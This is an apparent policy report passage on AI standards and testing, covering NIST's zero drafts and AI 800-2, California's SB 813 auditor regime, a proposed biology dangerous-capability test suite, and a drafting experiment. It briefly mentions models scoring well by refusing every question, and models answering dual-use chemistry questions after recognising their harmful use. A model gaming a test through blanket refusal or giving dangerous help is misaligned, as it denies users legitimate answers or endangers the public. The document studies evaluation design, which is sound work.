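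### NIST writes first and negotiates later

Several current projects combine procedures. NIST announced its "zero drafts" in March 2025 to speed up the writing of AI standards and involve more people. NIST proposes subjects and asks which to pursue, publishes an outline, collects comments, then writes and revises a draft. This expert drafting with consultation produces the first version, which NIST gives to a standards body whose members can change it by consensus.

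The pilot covers two of the four subjects NIST first offered: how to document datasets and models for the public, and how to plan the testing of AI systems. NIST takes comments by email, through a consortium and through a working group, and outside organisations can host listening sessions, according to *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, slides by the project's leader, Dunietz.

| Step | Documentation | Testing |
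|---|---|---|
| Comments due on the outline | 17 October 2025 | 12 September 2025 |
| First full draft | July 2026 | Still an outline on 30 July 2026 |
| Comments due on the full draft | 16 September 2026 | – |

The first full draft therefore took 16 months, which isn't obviously fast. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, explain that the final text will go to the American committee that takes part in ISO/IEC's work on AI. That committee has to propose it to the international committee, which has to accept it. NIST will then be "just one voice among many". If the international committee started in early 2027 and used the full 36 months that ISO/IEC allow, the standard would arrive in 2030. Starting from a complete draft should shorten this, but no zero draft has yet been through the process.

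Commenters on the documentation outline asked for different things. BSA (2025), the software industry's trade association, wanted different tiers of documentation and protection for sensitive business information. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, wanted more on whole AI systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The July draft lists protecting proprietary information among the outcomes a company should consider, but it does not cover whole systems.

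This doesn't show that industry won. NIST's stated reason is that system-level practice is less mature, and it may have planned to cover business secrets anyway. But the omission matters for safety because the draft defines a model so narrowly that it excludes separate filters, such as those that block dangerous biology questions. A company could document its model perfectly without mentioning one of its main safeguards. Amironesei and Dunietz recognise the difficulty and ask for a way to include such parts without covering everything else.

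### Guidance on running tests, but little on writing them

NIST's draft guidance AI 800-2 covers how to choose an automated benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft reflects the experience of CAISI, its AI centre, in testing models with leading American developers. NIST published the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It does not appear to have published a final version.

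Commenters included a group of civil rights organisations, in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), and academics who study how reliable AI agents are, in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Both published their own letters, but CAISI said it didn't plan to publish the feedback it received, so outsiders will struggle to tell whose suggestions changed AI 800-2. Comments on the zero drafts, by contrast, go into the public record. Publishing the letters would take almost no effort, and there seems to be no good reason for the same agency to publish comments on one document and not the other.

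In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes produced its own guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (Singapore AISI, 2026), which does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results. AI 800-2 likewise starts from benchmarks that already exist. But most of the faults found in expert tests came from how the questions were written or selected, so running the tests more carefully would not have fixed them.

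ISO/IEC 42119-8 should help to fill this gap. MLCommons says it will give guidance on constructing benchmarks and cover red-teaming and safety evaluation. As a consensus text, it would fit the division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi recommend if it kept to settled requirements. For instance, the committee could require developers to report each benchmark's error rate, its funders and the risks it leaves out, but it would be poorly suited to choosing next year's test questions.

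On the February 2026 panel recorded by Digital Watch, Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind said that lawmakers had already referred to standards that did not exist yet. She said her company had not invested heavily in standards before, but now considered them a priority because it needed them to comply. Companies that need a standard for compliance have a reason to finish one, but not necessarily to make it strict.

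### California chooses the testers

Under SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, California will decide who is competent to assess AI. The law does not set a safety standard or require a test. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an auditor can apply to become an "independent verification organisation" and must state which benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. A state agency sets the criteria for approval and can suspend an auditor for conflicts of interest or poor work.

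The tests will therefore come from the auditors or from whoever wrote the benchmarks they use. An approved auditor may charge the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But the company still picks its own auditor, as it does under the White House accord. Approved auditors must send the agency and the legislature annual summaries of their methods, which would make lenient auditors easier to spot.

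The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards and write the criteria. Including competitors is sensible because an engineer from one company can recognise when another company exaggerates how hard a test is to run. Consumer, labour and civil society organisations are only on a longer list of those the agency consults "as appropriate". This is a consultation because the agency makes the decisions, but it must report the groups' findings to the legislature.

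According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have created a commission on AI standards and safety and allowed audits against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law includes neither provision. It also makes hiring an auditor voluntary. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court can consider that the company had an audit, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

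Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote a companion law creating a register of AI auditors, told CBS News, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Under these laws, however, a company may decline the audit and still assess itself. OpenAI supported both bills. The software trade association opposed them because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

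The law gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria. Nine days after signing it, Newsom moved the deadline to 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. He also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, including placing auditors inside frontier companies and having them verify the companies' safety frameworks. The working groups now have about half the time the legislature allowed for the criteria. Approving auditors is a smaller job than writing the EU's standards, so the May deadline may be realistic, but new participants will have little time to learn.

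### A biology suite, step by step

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) lists apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons among Newsom's reasons for hurrying. Suppose a government wants a suite that tests whether a model gives dangerous help in biology. The procedure below is a proposal that draws on evidence about other tests and standards.

The government first sets the level of concern in words rather than as a score. For example, the government might say that a model must not let a person with ordinary training do something dangerous that they couldn't do with a textbook and a search engine. Biosecurity specialists advise on how likely and how serious the harm would be. A panel of citizens chosen by lottery considers what people would give up to prevent that harm, such as how many harmless questions from students and doctors they would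 let a model refuse. Developers give evidence about costs in public, but they don't vote.

Biologists who don't work for a developer then write the questions. *DualChem*, a chemistry test that Scale AI made with NIST's centre, is a useful precedent. Experts selected its 600 questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. Many are about procedures with both good and bad uses, because obviously malicious requests are too easy to recognise. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 models averaged 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%. Models often answered even after recognising that a question could have a harmful use.

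The biology suite needs to test both how accurately a model can answer and which questions it will answer for users. Testers should run the dangerous questions once with the model's safeguards switched off, to measure accuracy, and once with them on, to see what answers a user would get. Nurses, teachers and students should write a further set of legitimate questions, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. A second biologist should answer every technical question without seeing the official answer, since reviewers who start from it tend to repeat its mistakes.

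A government testing institute guards the questions, which is fairly close to current American practice. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards. CAISI can also test in classified settings. In the proposed suite, each writer sees only their own questions, and outside scientists with security clearance check a random sample every year. They should publish the sample size as well as the result, because if they check 60 questions and find no faults, the true fault rate could still be nearly 5%.

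Developers can try the test format at any time with a set of harmless questions to find software problems before the real test, but they never see the real questions in advance. A company that disputes a result can ask for a review by specialists who don't know which company complained. If the company needs to see a question to dispute it, the institute retires that question afterwards.

Specialists will disagree about how dangerous some answers are. Each should give a rating and a reason before any discussion, so that senior colleagues don't sway the others. The institute should keep every rating and report how the result would change if it counted an answer as dangerous whenever, say, two of five specialists thought so. If a model passes by majority vote but fails under the stricter count, the institute should tell the government before the release and include the minority's reasons.

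The government announces in advance what will trigger a revision:

- The best models score above 90% with safeguards off, so the questions can no longer separate them.
- The yearly check finds faults in more than 5% of the sample. The institute then also rescores earlier results.
- Someone leaks questions, or a model reproduces details that it could only have seen in the test.
- A real incident, or a study of people doing harmless laboratory tasks, suggests that the scores don't predict how much a model helps.
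- A year passes.

The institute can replace questions on its own authority. Any change to the level of concern goes back to the government and a new citizens' panel. The numbers in the list are only illustrations, and specialists would need to choose better ones.

Under this arrangement, the public has to trust an institute whose questions it can't see, and the government behind it may want its own country's companies to succeed. The outside checks reduce this problem without removing it. But publishing the questions would spoil the test and might help someone do harm, and leaving the test to the developers would create a larger conflict of interest.

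### An experiment on drafting

Researchers could test these ideas directly on a standard that has many separate modules.

1. They pair modules on similarly difficult subjects, such as incident reporting and model documentation.
2. They toss a coin for each pair. Experts write one module alone, and write the other with developers' engineers and people whom the standard affects. Both groups get the same deadline, budget and maximum number of requirements.
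3. Before anyone publishes the modules, auditors record what each developer already does.
4. An editor puts all the modules into the same style. Specialists who don't know who wrote them then score how much each requirement demands beyond existing practice.
5. A year later, auditors who also don't know who wrote the modules check which requirements each developer carries out.

The specialists score how demanding each requirement is before learning whether companies met it, because knowing that they had would make it look easier. The result can't be interpreted without these scores, since participants may have bargained for easier requirements. If developers carry out 50% of the expert requirements and 65% of the participatory ones, the participatory modules achieve more only if their requirements are at least 77% as demanding (50 ÷ 65). This assumes that equally demanding requirements are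 equally useful.

The researchers also need enough requirements to distinguish a real difference from luck. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65%, and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no real difference. The standard formula gives the number needed in each arm of the experiment:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 167

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The bracket with four numbers measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.15 is the difference to detect.

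The formula assumes that a company meets or misses each requirement independently, like separate coin tosses, but the same managers, budget and safety team affect all of them. A company that cuts its safety team might miss twenty requirements for that reason alone.

In a simpler experiment, five companies might follow an expert text and five others a participatory one. With 34 requirements per company, each arm would have 170 results, but results from the same company are correlated. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of requirements per company and r is how strongly results within a company are correlated. If r is 0.2, the 170 results are equivalent to only about 22 independent ones. Longer texts would barely help, since with five companies per arm the figure can never exceed 25 at that correlation.

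Randomising modules is better because every company faces both kinds of module, so a careful company raises the figures for both. But companies may respond differently to participation. If the gain averages 15 points and typically varies by 20 points between companies, the researchers would need about 16 companies, even if they measured each one perfectly. Only 12 had published a safety framework by December 2025, and some would probably refuse to take part. The number of modules also matters because one unusually good chair can improve every requirement in a module.

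Researchers could begin with a standard that more organisations can use. NIST's documentation draft is for any organisation that provides or uses products with AI, so a trial based on it could recruit hundreds of organisations. The result might not hold for frontier developers, which have more money at stake and more influence over the drafters.
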